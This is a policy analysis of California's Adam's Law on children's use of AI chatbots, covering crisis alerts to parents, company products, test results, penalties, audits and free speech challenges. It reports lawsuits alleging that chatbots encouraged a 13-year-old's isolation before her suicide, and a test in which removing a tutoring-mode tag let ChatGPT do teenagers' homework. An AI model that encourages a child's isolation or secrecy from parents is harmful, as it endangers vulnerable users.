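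The high threshold is the best answer to the worry about confidentiality. An operator doesn't have to alert parents when a teenager tells a chatbot about a breakup, a failed exam or a first cigarette. But the threshold only determines when the operator must act. Section 21812 doesn't prohibit alerts below it, so an operator might choose to tell parents about much less serious matters, subject to the law's restrictions on sharing a child's personal information. Children will judge the system by the alerts their friends' parents receive, and an operator that alerts parents too readily could lose the trust of children in real danger.

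### When the parent is the danger

An alert can endanger some children. A boy may be suicidal because his father hits him, or because he is gay and expects his parents to throw him out if they learn of it. Even an alert that reveals only that he is at risk will lead his parents to ask why, and perhaps to search his phone.

LGBTQ young people have also lost some of the specialist help that helplines once offered. In 2025 the Trump administration ended federal funding for 988's dedicated LGBTQ youth service, which had handled about 10% of all 988 contacts, according to KFF's *Demand for 988 Continues to Grow at Third Anniversary*. California moved to provide specialist counsellors through its own crisis centres, but EDGE Media Network's *Newsom enacts LGBTQ youth bills into law* reported that officials expected the extra training to take months. A separate California measure made it easier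 for young people to find the helpline number of the Trevor Project, an LGBTQ youth non-profit. Adam's Law accepts a helpline "equivalent" to 988, so an operator could show a specialist line beside the national one.

The law's exception for a risk of serious harm is meant for children like this boy, but it helps only if the operator knows about the risk. The most obvious source is the conversation, though a child may describe an unsafe home indirectly, by mentioning that she locks her door at night or dreads the weekend. A search for words such as "abuse" would miss many of these hints. The operator could also keep a record of what she said months ago, because the law's limits on memory exempt information needed for her safety. A teacher or friend might report the risk through the public channel that operators will have to provide.

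It would often be simpler for the chatbot to ask the child, before sending an alert, whether telling her mother would be unsafe. Some children will lie to stop the alert, and a suicidal child has an obvious motive to do so. If she says it would be unsafe, the operator could offer the helpline alone and still comply with the law while an employee checks whether her claim fits the rest of the conversation. If the operator wrongly withholds the alert, the child could lose her parents' help during the crisis, but an alert to a dangerous home could expose her to violence that same night. Neither mistake is clearly worse in every case, so a rule of always or never believing the child would be hard to defend.

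When a parent and child link their accounts, the operator could also privately invite the child to name another adult to contact in a crisis, such as an aunt or a school counsellor. Contacting that adult would not count as notifying a parent under section 21812, but the operator could satisfy the law by offering the helpline and contact the adult as well. Both the child and that adult would need to agree in advance. Some children with violent parents would still name nobody, and the operator would then have little information to act on.

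The helpline is the safer choice when the operator seriously doubts that the child's home is safe. But many respondents in a recent survey worried that contacting 988 could lead to forced hospitalisation, according to Scientific American. A 2024 white paper found that emergency interventions against a caller's will are rare, and a chatbot could tell a hesitant child this before showing the helpline button.

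False alarms raise a related problem, because a parent who cannot reach the child may call the police. Schools that use software to scan pupils' accounts for signs of self-harm must also decide whom to alert and when. SB 1318, a California bill on schools' suicide prevention policies, sought to limit police involvement to cases where a pupil's life is in imminent danger. An operator could apply the same principle by stating in the alert how certain it is that the child is in danger, and by suggesting that parents call the child or a neighbour first if the danger is unclear. If a child has said she will harm herself within the hour, a parent who is far away should call for emergency help.

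### The danger of silence

Bereaved parents tend to see the balance differently, because the harm they know came from a conversation they never saw. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the family of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, alleges in a lawsuit that Character.AI's chatbots encouraged her isolation over months before she died by suicide in 2023. Adam Raine's parents make a similar allegation about ChatGPT. In a statement in the California State Senate's press release, they call the protections children had before the law "vastly inadequate" and welcome the law as a "much needed step forward", though they do not mention alerts specifically.

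In their December 2025 letter, the 42 attorneys general asked chatbot makers to stop their products from encouraging secrecy from parents. They also asked each company to publish a protocol on whether and when it would report worrying conversations about self-harm to parents, mental health professionals or the police. They let each company decide what its protocol should say, which suggests that they did not consider automatic alerts the only acceptable answer.

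Bereaved parents have also supported laws that don't require companies to alert a parent. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer III died after forming a romantic attachment to a Character.AI chatbot, praised one such law, SB 243, in 2025. She said that companies at last had a legal duty to protect people who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, according to CP24's *California enacts first US law requiring AI chatbot safety measures* (2025).

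The parents' argument is strong when a child confides only in a chatbot. A worried friend can tell a teacher, and a therapist can call the family, but when a child uses a chatbot alone at night, nobody else may learn of the crisis. If the operator knows that the child may die but protects her privacy by telling nobody who could reach her, she loses her best chance of rescue. That chance matters more than a teenager's interest in keeping a secret from loving parents.

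However, the lawsuits describe months of conversations, and Adam's Law addresses only the last stage. It keeps ordinary confidences private by not alerting parents until the danger is imminent. A lower threshold would give a family like the Peraltas more time, but it would also send far more alerts about children who were only sad, and to more homes where an alert is unsafe. People who otherwise agree can disagree about where to set the threshold, because it depends on how many children would stop confiding and how many parents would respond well.

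Helplines can help reach parents earlier without an alert. Counsellors at krisenchat recommend, when necessary, that young users seek further help from a trusted adult (Baldofski, Kohls and colleagues, 2023, *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking*). A chatbot could encourage the same step weeks before a crisis, when the child still has time to choose whom to tell.

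## What do chatbot products already do, and what must change by July 2027?

ChatGPT and Meta AI already refer teenagers in distress to helplines, and both can alert a parent with a linked account after a person reviews the conversation. Testers have found ChatGPT's alerts slow or missing. By 1 July 2027, OpenAI will have to turn off ChatGPT's memory for children under 16 unless a parent allows it, and limit how long any child can use the chatbot. OpenAI supported the law but did not announce how it would comply. Companies that exclude children can avoid most of this work.

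### ChatGPT's parental controls

Parental controls have been available to all ChatGPT users since 29 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025). Either the parent or the teenager can send an invitation to link accounts, and the other must accept it. The parent can then set quiet hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, or turn off features such as memory and voice. The teenager cannot change these settings while the accounts are linked, but can end the link at any time. OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager does so, although Adam's Law will not require this notice.

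Distress alerts began at the same time. Software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team reviews what it flags. The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025) noted that OpenAI did not specify who the reviewers were. In August 2026, Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that full-time employees review all flagged content before the company notifies a parent, which it aims to do within an hour of the teenager's message.

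OpenAI's current help page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, describes an alert to parents that briefly states the type of concern and, where available, includes links to support. The alert contains no transcript, and OpenAI's support staff will not provide one.

Each teenager can link to only one parent. If the parents live apart, the alert may go to the one who isn't with the child that night. If the linked parent is violent, OpenAI has no second adult to contact. OpenAI already lets adults name a "Trusted Contact" whom it may notify of a serious concern about suicide. It could extend that feature to teenagers.

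OpenAI has since extended its alerts beyond self-harm. According to a 13 July 2026 update to *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish page of the original announcement, OpenAI notifies parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. The update excludes fictional writing, gaming and general anger. OpenAI is also gradually introducing notices for when ChatGPT ends a conversation or an account is temporarily suspended over concerns about violence. Adam's Law requires none of these notices because its crisis procedure covers only suicide and self-harm.

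### ChatGPT for Teens

The teen mode that OpenAI launched in August 2026 includes break reminders, cues that ChatGPT is an AI, and new parental alerts about eating disorders, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). A teenager without a linked parent gets the teen mode but no parental alerts.

The experts Engadget interviewed that month wanted independent tests before anyone recommended it. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media pointed out that OpenAI had not published how often its age estimates were wrong. Josh Golin, executive director of Fairplay, a non-profit that campaigns for children's online safety, doubted that OpenAI had hired enough reviewers and asked how many chats they reviewed each day.

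Golin's doubt about staffing is reasonable. In the earlier example, reviewing every flagged conversation for one million child users took 23 full-time employees. Under the same assumptions, an operator with ten million child users would need about 230, and more at busy hours to meet a one-hour target.

Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, was more positive about the eating disorder alerts, because one of the most effective treatments for teenagers relies on their parents. She acknowledged that some parents are unhelpful or contribute to the problem. All three experts saw the need to link accounts as a weakness. OpenAI confirmed to Engadget that it alerts only parents with linked accounts, and did not clarify what it would do about a teenager whose account isn't linked.

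### Meta AI, Gemini and Character.AI

Meta began with alerts about searches, announcing in February 2026 that Instagram would notify supervising parents if their children repeatedly searched for terms clearly associated with suicide or self-harm (Ortutay, 2026).

In July Meta extended parental alerts to conversations with Meta AI, its chatbot. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) describes a dedicated AI system that looks for references to self-harm, including subtle ones, and a person who reviews every flagged chat before an alert goes out. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent anyway and accepts that some alerts will be unnecessary. The alerts started in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to offer them to supervising parents worldwide by the end of 2026.

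Only parents who use Instagram's supervision tools get these alerts, and few teenagers' accounts had supervision at the end of 2022.

Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services if a conversation suggests an imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 referrals worldwide in 2025. Contacting emergency services might save a child's life, but it is not one of the two actions that satisfy Adam's Law.

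New Mexico may also make Meta redesign these features. According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, a court there ordered the company in August 2026 to overhaul its safeguards for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including those that involve AI chatbots.

Common Sense Media (2025) and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab tested Google's Gemini alongside ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI. All four had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions that affect young people. According to Education Week (2025), Meta replied that the test took place before important updates. The findings concern the chatbots' replies, so they do not show whether Google alerts parents or limits children's time on Gemini.

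Character.AI chose to ban users under 18. The company has since gone bankrupt and its platform is being sold, and the buyer will have to decide whether to keep the ban. If the buyer readmits children after 1 July 2027, it will need all the required protections in place from the first day.

### How the alerts performed in tests

Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's parental alerts in November 2025, soon after their launch. Torney told Engadget that after explicit messages about suicide and self-harm, warnings took from 24 to more than 48 hours to reach the parent's account, and sometimes never came.

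In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers sent 990 prompts over several weeks before the August launch, using an account registered to a 13-year-old. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of the prompts called for a crisis resource. The testing produced two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first crisis-level message. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from another such account. These also produced two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the subject that triggered it.

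The alerts that do arrive may therefore be coming faster, though four alerts are too few to be confident. The two later alerts omitted the time of the conversation, so a parent could not tell whether it had happened an hour or a day earlier. OpenAI also sent no further alerts when the testers kept writing about the same subjects.

Because its newly created accounts produced no alerts, the institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history. That may be right, but the test had other differences that could explain the silence:

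- OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before it can send alerts. Testers had linked some of the new accounts for less time than that, though others for longer.
- The new accounts used the free version of ChatGPT, while the account that produced the two later alerts was a paid one.
- One of those alerts dates from 28 August, three days after the second round of testing began. That account can hardly have had weeks of crisis conversations behind it, unless testers had also used it earlier.

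The test is also an imperfect guide to compliance with Adam's Law. The testers divided the new accounts evenly among four invented teenagers, two of whom had eating disorders. OpenAI promises alerts about eating disorders, but the law's crisis procedure does not require them. A third teenager was suicidal and lived with an abusive father. Alerting him could have put her in danger, so sending no alert may have been the right result, even if it happened by accident.

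Even so, OpenAI had promised more than this. The waiting period after linking is also a problem, because a worried parent may link the accounts on the same evening the child is in danger. Adam's Law contains no such waiting period. The institute also reports that AI mental health apps designed for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of similar disclosures. Those apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, but a court deciding what "as soon as practicable" means might look at their response times and at OpenAI's own one-hour target.

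### How the products compare with the law

The table compares the three products with what Adam's Law will require from July 2027. "Unknown" means that the company statements and tests described above do not show whether the product meets the requirement. When a threat is imminent, an operator needs to meet only one of the requirements in the second and third rows. The fourth row applies only if the operator notifies a parent.

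| Requirement | ChatGPT | Meta AI | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral to a crisis service | Yes, but often missing in tests | Yes, according to Meta | Unknown |
| Alert to a linked parent | Yes, after staff review | Yes, for supervised Instagram accounts, after review | Unknown |
| Direct connection to a helpline | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Notice to the child that a parent is being told | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
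| Default settings that only a parent can change | Partly | Unknown | Unknown |
| Limits of one hour per session and two hours per day | Not among its listed settings | Unknown | Unknown |
| Memory off by default | No, on in most places | Unknown | Unknown |

The gap in the fourth row would be easy to fix. OpenAI tells teenagers on a help page that a linked parent may receive safety notifications, but few children read help pages. The introduction to ChatGPT for Teens has a well-being screen that promises "extra care with sensitive topics" and possible break reminders. OpenAI could put the required warning about notifying parents there, or on the screen where the teenager agrees to link accounts with a parent. It would still need a separate message for when it notifies a parent.

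### What OpenAI has announced, and what it would have to change

In a letter to Governor Newsom dated 28 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) strongly supported SB 1119. Three days later, its vice president for global policy, Ann O'Leary, published a similar statement, *OpenAI supports California’s bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026). Both documents list provisions the company supports, including independent audits and crisis support. Neither list includes the block on memory or the time limits, and neither document announces a change to ChatGPT. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens before the Legislature's final votes and presented it as already reflecting the bill's approach.

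The changes that follow are therefore not OpenAI's announced plans. They come from comparing its current settings with the statute.

The law conflicts most clearly with ChatGPT's memory feature, which is on by default for teen accounts except in some regions. From July 2027 OpenAI will have to turn memory off for children under 16, while 16- and 17-year-olds may keep it if OpenAI has effective guardrails. ChatGPT for Teens currently treats ages 13 to 17 as one group, so OpenAI would need to either create two versions of the teen mode or apply the stricter rule to all teens. Two versions should be manageable, because the age signal from a phone already separates 13- to 15-year-olds from older teenagers. OpenAI could use the same age split for the ability to block a child's access completely, which the law requires only for children under 16.

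Quiet hours cannot replace the new time limits. A parent who blocks ChatGPT from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. still leaves the child 15 hours a day to use it. The law requires OpenAI to count the minutes a child spends chatting, even if no parent has opened the settings.

Teenagers without a linked parent currently have more control over ChatGPT than the law will allow. They cannot turn off its filter for sensitive content, but they set their own quiet hours. Unlinking also removes a parent's restrictions. For example, if a parent has turned off Health, a feature that can connect to medical data, unlinking makes it available again. After July 2027, unlinking will have to return the account to the law's default settings. A 14-year-old whose mother allows four hours a day would then be limited to two if he unlinked, which gives him a reason to stay linked.

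OpenAI will also have to make these limits harder to remove than Study Hours, one of its current parental controls. During Study Hours, which a linked parent can set, new chats begin in a tutoring mode that guides the student instead of simply giving answers. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that the feature added a short tag to each message, which the teenager could delete. Once the tag was deleted, ChatGPT completed every assignment the testers gave it. Adam's Law does not require Study Hours, but a daily time limit that a child could remove so easily would not be a setting that only a parent can change.

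A less obvious conflict concerns training. The current help page lists the setting that lets OpenAI use a teenager's conversations to improve its models as on by default. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, an earlier version of the page, listed it as off. Section 21813 will limit an operator's use of a child's personal information to what is necessary for a few purposes, such as providing or maintaining the service the child requested. OpenAI could argue that improving its models is part of maintaining ChatGPT. But teenagers can still use the chatbot after a parent turns this setting off, so training on their conversations does not seem necessary.

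### Exclude children, restrict everyone or build a teen mode?

Operators avoid the most work by excluding children, which removes the need for the crisis procedure, default settings, risk assessments, independent audits and interface tests. This will appeal to small companies and to makers of companion apps built around romance. The law requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, so a romance app would have little left to offer a teenager.

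But the exemption applies only once the operator has determined users' ages in the way the law requires. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, OpenAI left users in adult mode after they said they were 13. A company that banned children but did the same would have difficulty showing that it kept them out.

Treating every user as a child mostly postpones the age check until an adult asks the operator to lift the settings. OpenAI already has a suitable procedure for this. Adults it has placed in teen mode by mistake can verify their age, and their account should update within an hour. A homework helper, for instance, would seldom need to run such a check.

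For a large general assistant, a teen mode is probably the best choice. The company can apply extra settings and filters to teenagers' accounts, as OpenAI does, so adults keep the full service and the company does not have to maintain two chatbots. If the modes are comparable enough, the law also lets one risk assessment cover both. An operator can also set a minimum age for children, as OpenAI does by requiring users to be at least 13.

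The difficulty is deciding which accounts should get the teen mode. Mistaking a child for an adult does far more harm than the reverse, so it makes sense to apply the teen mode when a user's age is in doubt. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it would do this, but the institute's tests with adult accounts suggest that its system needs more evidence than a child's own statement of their age.

### Choosing the crisis route

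An operator without reviewers will probably choose the helpline. A button that calls or texts 988 costs little and works at any hour, while a parental alert with human review needs trained staff day and night. A small company could also send alerts automatically, but parents would then receive many false alarms.

OpenAI and Meta have already built parental alerts, which are the expensive part. Every operator needs the helpline connection for children without a linked parent, so both companies could add the button and keep their alerts at little extra cost. Either company could stop sending the alerts and still comply with section 21812, but withdrawing a safety feature because the law had made it optional would be embarrassing.

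However, many of the companies' existing alerts involve cases that would not meet the law's threshold of a credible and imminent threat. OpenAI alerts parents to signs of acute distress and disordered eating, and Meta alerts them even when a teenager's intent is ambiguous. The companies could keep sending such alerts, because section 21813 allows them to use a child's information to protect user safety. But reviewers would need to mark which cases meet the threshold, since a notice sent under the crisis procedure also triggers the duty to preserve conversations for three years. An operator that did not want to sort its alerts could treat them all as meeting the threshold, but it would then have to keep many more sensitive conversations.

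Reviewers would also need a new question on their form about whether the child has said anything to suggest that the parent is dangerous. Meta's practice of alerting the parent in cases of doubt is sensible when reviewers are unsure whether a teenager means to hurt herself, but it would be a bad rule when they are unsure whether the parent will hurt her.

### Keeping safety information while memory is off

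OpenAI defends memory partly on safety grounds. O'Leary argues that context from earlier conversations helps ChatGPT apply safeguards consistently and recognise concerning patterns. This is a good reason to keep some information about a child, but a weak objection to the law's default setting, because under the statute, information necessary for a child's safety does not count as memory.

Her argument about learning is stronger. If the chatbot could not use earlier conversations, a 14-year-old working on a history project for a month would have to explain the project again in each new one. The law lets the operator keep the student's preferences, including educational settings, so ChatGPT could remember that she wants hints instead of answers. It would need a parent's permission to remember what she had written about the French Revolution.

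An operator will probably need two separate stores. One would hold ordinary memories and stay empty while memory is off. The other would hold short safety notes, such as the date of a crisis, the help the chatbot offered, and whether the child had said her home was unsafe. The chatbot could consult those notes when judging risk but should not bring them up in unrelated conversations, because a child who once mentioned self-harm may not want to hear about it every time she says she is tired.

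The word "necessary" should also keep the safety notes short. If an operator stored whole conversations in case they later mattered for safety, the notes would amount to ordinary memory. Conversations that the operator must preserve after notifying a parent or learning of serious self-harm could go into a third, locked archive that the chatbot never reads.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested teen accounts with memory on, so its results do not show how well ChatGPT would detect a crisis with memory off. OpenAI could repeat the same conversations with memory off before July 2027. If referrals or alerts became less reliable, its safety notes would be incomplete.

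### Making controls easy to find

From July 2027, operators must design their interfaces so that children and parents can reasonably find, understand and use the protections. By 1 January 2028, and every two years after that, they must test the design with representative samples of both groups and document their design decisions. An operator may therefore launch the new controls six months before testing them, though it would be wiser to test first.

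Golin told Engadget that most parents do not use oversight tools, partly because companies deliberately make them hard to find and use. Engadget also cites a report by the Cybersafety Research Center, which tested 86 safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and found that 51 either did not work as described or were difficult to use.

A parent must complete six steps on the web to link accounts in ChatGPT, from opening the settings to sending the invitation, and the teenager must then accept it. The help page includes instructions for when the invitation opens ChatGPT but shows no way to accept. A useful test would therefore follow a parent and child, each on their own device, from the first menu to a working link. OpenAI has made some later steps easier by letting parents ask ChatGPT to change a setting and then approve the change, but this does not work for quiet hours.

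The statute does not define "representative" or set a pass mark. A sample that included only confident English speakers would miss many of the parents who most need help, and 17-year-olds cannot represent 13-year-olds. A small sample can also miss problems. If one parent in 20 cannot complete the link, a test with 20 randomly chosen parents has a 36% chance of including no such parent, compared with about 5% for a test with 60.

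Operators should also test what people believe the controls do. OpenAI's help page warns that its safety notifications are not real-time monitoring and may miss some concerns, but a parent who has linked an account may assume that no notification means the child is safe. Operators could ask parents what they expect to be told, and how soon, which would reveal that mistake. They could also ask children what they think their parents can read, since a child who wrongly believes that a parent sees every message may stop asking for help.

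## How are the duties enforced, and what could overturn them?

Public prosecutors will be able to seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation of Adam's Law, and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue, though not over every duty. Many failures will be hard to detect from outside the company, and the first independent audits are not due until January 2029. If a court overturns part of the law, it will probably do so on free speech grounds, and the time limits are more vulnerable to that challenge than the crisis referral. Congress could also override state rules like these, though the proposals it discussed in 2026 differed in how much state law they would override.

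### What a violation can cost

Section 21816 lets the Attorney General, district attorneys and some city and county attorneys sue an operator. They must show at least negligence to win a civil penalty, so an operator that took reasonable care and still missed a child in danger should not owe one.

Suppose a careless update removes the direct connection to 988, and 200 children without linked accounts reach the crisis step before anyone notices. The operator could owe up to $1 million for one negligent violation affecting that many children, or up to $3 million if it removed the connection on purpose. The court may set any lower amount.

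The statute does not define "affected child", and for a large operator the definition could change the maximum more than a thousandfold. In the earlier example of an operator with one million child users, human reviewers confirmed about 655 alerts a week. If the operator acted on none of them for a week, and only those children count, the maximum for negligence is about $3.3 million. If every child who used the faulty product counts, it is $5 billion. The narrower reading makes more sense, because a child who never needs a crisis button is not affected when it is missing.

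An operator that negligently left memory on by default for 100,000 14-year-olds could be liable for up to $500 million, because the setting would have affected all of them. A mistake in a default setting could therefore cost more than a failure in a crisis. This odd result comes from counting the children affected without weighing how much harm each one suffered.

It is also unclear how to count violations. If a daily time limit fails for the same 200 children for 30 days, a prosecutor could count that as one violation or 30, for a maximum penalty of $1 million or $30 million.

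Penalties go to the office of the prosecutor who brought the case, or to a state enforcement fund if the Attorney General did. This gives local prosecutors a reason to take such cases, but families get none of the money. Among public prosecutors, only the Attorney General has express power to seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. A district attorney could therefore win penalties for a broken crisis procedure but might not be able to get an order to fix it.

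### What families can sue over

A child who suffers "actual harm" because of a violation can sue for damages, legal fees and an injunction, and a parent or guardian can sue on the child's behalf. This right applies to violations of section 21812(d)(1) to (5), which includes the crisis procedure, the parent-only default settings and the limits on what a chatbot may say to a child. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress.

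The right to sue does not cover section 21812.5. If an operator learns that a boy has seriously harmed himself and never tells his parents, or deletes the conversations, the parents cannot sue under Adam's Law for that failure. They would have to persuade a prosecutor to act, or use the violation as evidence of carelessness in an ordinary negligence suit. This omission is hard to justify, because the notice is for parents, who are the most likely to discover that it never came.

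Families also cannot use this right against a company that bans children but lets one in by mistake, because the duties in section 21812(d) apply only to operators that allow children. Only a prosecutor can enforce the age rule.

A civil plaintiff normally has to prove that the violation more likely than not contributed to the harm, which will often be difficult. Suppose a girl harms herself after an operator fails to show her the helpline button. In the Dutch trial, only about a third of reluctant participants pressed such a button, so the operator would argue that she probably would not have pressed it. Her lawyers would have a better case if she had asked the chatbot how to reach someone. A family whose child had a linked account might argue that a parent would have stepped in if notified, but the operator could reply that the law allowed it to offer the helpline instead of notifying the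 parent.

Section 21816 does not mention a child who has died. California law generally lets a dead person's representative bring the claims that person had, so a court would probably allow the child's representative to sue under this section. Adam's Law leaves other remedies in place, so the parents could also bring their own wrongful death claim, as the Raines have done.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June version of the bill would have let prosecutors and families seek punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. The enacted text drops the term but still allows "any other relief the court deems proper". A judge could reasonably treat the deletion as deliberate. The enacted text also bars private suits under the Unfair Competition Law that rest on a violation of Adam's Law.

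### The separate right to sue under SB 243

SB 243 has its own right to sue, which Adam's Law does not repeal. It is easier to use in some ways.

| | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Anyone who suffers an "injury in fact", including adults | A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf |
| Crisis duties covered | The self-harm protocol for all users | The crisis procedure for children |
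| Damages | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual damages |
| Minimum harm | No set amount | Over $1,000 if financial, serious distress if emotional |
| Legal fees | Yes | Yes |

The $1,000 minimum matters when a harm is real but hard to value in dollars. If a 16-year-old wrote three times that he wanted to die and never got a referral, his family could argue for $3,000 under SB 243 without putting a value on his distress. They would still have to show that the missing referrals injured him. The $3,000 would not cover a lawsuit, but if the family won, the operator would also owe their reasonable legal fees.

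From July 2027, a family could sue under both SB 1119 and SB 243 over the same conversation, though a court would presumably not compensate them twice for one injury. A family could sue an operator that bans children under SB 243 but not SB 1119.

### How would a failure come to light?

An alert that was never sent is the hardest failure to detect. The parents do not know there was anything to report, and if the classifier did not flag the conversation, the operator may not know either.

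The child safety policy that operators must publish will help outsiders detect simpler failures. A journalist or prosecutor can compare the policy with the product, for example by opening a test account and checking whether the chat stops after an hour. If the policy describes a helpline button that testers cannot find, they can ask the operator to explain why. But the policy only has to be a "high-level description", so the operator need not disclose in it how often the classifier misses a child.

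The operator's own channel for incident reports will help less, because the company has little reason to pass on evidence against itself. Unlike the enacted text, the June version of the bill would have let people who used this channel see other reports made through it, so a parent could have learned that others had the same problem.

The Attorney General has until 1 January 2028 to open a public channel for complaints about companion chatbots. Parents can write to the Attorney General before then, but a dedicated channel should make it easier to notice when many families report the same fault.

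Prosecutors could also use the annual reports that SB 243 requires. If a company with millions of users reported only a few dozen crisis referrals, prosecutors would have reason to question whether its detection worked.

### Audits from 2029

By 1 January 2029, operators must complete an independent audit of chatbots already on the market. After that date, a new chatbot needs an audit before its public release. Operators must repeat the audit every two years, and before releasing a substantial modification that their own risk assessment links to a higher risk for children.

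The auditor must assess whether the operator has followed policies that meet each requirement in the law. Those requirements include section 21812.5, so an audit could expose a missing parental notice even though no family can sue over it. The auditor must also describe the tests the operator used to check whether its protections work. If an operator has measured how many children in crisis its system misses, the audit is a likely place for that number to appear.

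The public may never see the full report. The operator only has to post a high-level summary within 90 days of receiving the report, and send a fuller summary to the Attorney General within 30 business days. The Attorney General can obtain the report itself "for cause" but must keep it confidential. The operator must keep an unredacted copy while it offers the chatbot and for five years afterward, so a family's lawyers could ask for it during a lawsuit, though the operator would probably resist.

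The June version was stricter. It called for annual audits, a yearly public report by the Attorney General and access to anonymised audit data for academic researchers.

Operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year are exempt from the audit until 2032. Many operators of apps built purely for companionship probably fall below that figure, although users may be more attached to these apps than to a general assistant. The exemption covers only the audit, so small operators face the same penalties as large ones.

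### Which version of the audit section applies?

The enacted text contains two versions of section 21814. The first applies only if another bill, AB 1405, becomes law and takes effect by 1 January 2027, and the second applies otherwise. AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). California statutes normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so the first version should apply.

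AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and, from 1 January 2029, bars anyone unregistered from conducting a "covered AI audit". Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes such an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. A child safety audit fits that description. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed AB 1405 because it would create California-specific rules while national and international standards were still developing.

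The two laws could leave the first round of audits outside the independence rules for auditors. Operators must finish those audits by 1 January 2029, which is also the state's deadline for opening the auditor registry. Unless the registry opens early, operators that meet the deadline will have to use unregistered auditors. The independence rules in the Legislature's summary of AB 1405 apply to registered auditors. Among other things, they bar an auditor from seeking a job with the company during the audit and from auditing a company in which the auditor has a compromising interest.

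The unused version of section 21814 had its own independence rules, which prohibited payments that depended on the audit's result and required the lead auditor to certify the findings under penalty of perjury. The version that should apply omits these rules, presumably because its drafters were relying on AB 1405. It still requires an "independent third-party auditor", so an operator cannot use its own staff, but the first audits may have weaker safeguards than later ones.

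### Are a chatbot's replies protected speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. Adam's Law does both if a chatbot's replies count as speech.

The best-known ruling on that question came in May 2025, in a wrongful death suit against Character.AI. Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in central Florida refused to dismiss claims against the app's developers, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). The developers had compared conversations with the app's characters to conversations with video game characters, and the Supreme Court has treated video games as protected speech.

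Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights* reported that Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". The ruling is narrower than the headline because it left the question open for later in the case. Conway also found that the company could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive the "speech". This finding could help an operator challenge Adam's Law, because a two-hour limit restricts what a child can read whether or not the chatbot has rights.

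The ruling does not bind courts in California, and an appeals court is unlikely to review it. Google and Character.AI settled suits in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. The argument continues in a federal case described in Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, in which a woman whose husband died in a mass shooting at Florida State University disputes OpenAI's First Amendment defense.

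In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, an opponent of liability argued that people should be able to create works without fearing a jury's verdict over harmful behaviour by "a tiny fraction of the audience". Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, replied that the Constitution does not automatically protect speech, and noted that some states make it a crime to tell someone to kill themselves. Her point applies well to a chatbot that encourages suicide, but it does not help California defend the time limits.

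### Which duties could a free speech challenge remove?

**The time limits** are probably the most vulnerable part of the law. DLA Piper's *Virginia’s Social Media Time‑Limit Law for Minors Blocked* (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026 a federal court in Virginia blocked a state law limiting minors' daily time on social media. The court issued a preliminary injunction, which stops enforcement while a case continues. California could argue that a companion chatbot differs from social media because the child is not talking to other people, and that a parent may lift the limit. But the limit applies to everything a child does with a general assistant, so a court could easily find it too broad.

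Courts have ruled both for and against other state laws on children's use of social media. In December 2025, a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law against features that platforms know can have harmful effects, because it covered too much protected speech (Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025)). In June 2026, the federal Sixth Circuit appeals court upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis, in *netchoice*, a collection of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, criticise that decision for relying on one-sided horror stories. The Supreme Court had already let Mississippi enforce age checks and parental consent while a challenge continued. These decisions don't settle the question for California, but they suggest that an industry victory in a trial court might not last.

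**The crisis referral** is much safer from legal challenge. Courts are usually more willing to let the government require factual, uncontroversial information, such as a helpline number. Health warnings are easier to dispute. In November 2025, a federal judge blocked a Colorado law that required social media companies to tell minors about the health effects of using their platforms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025).

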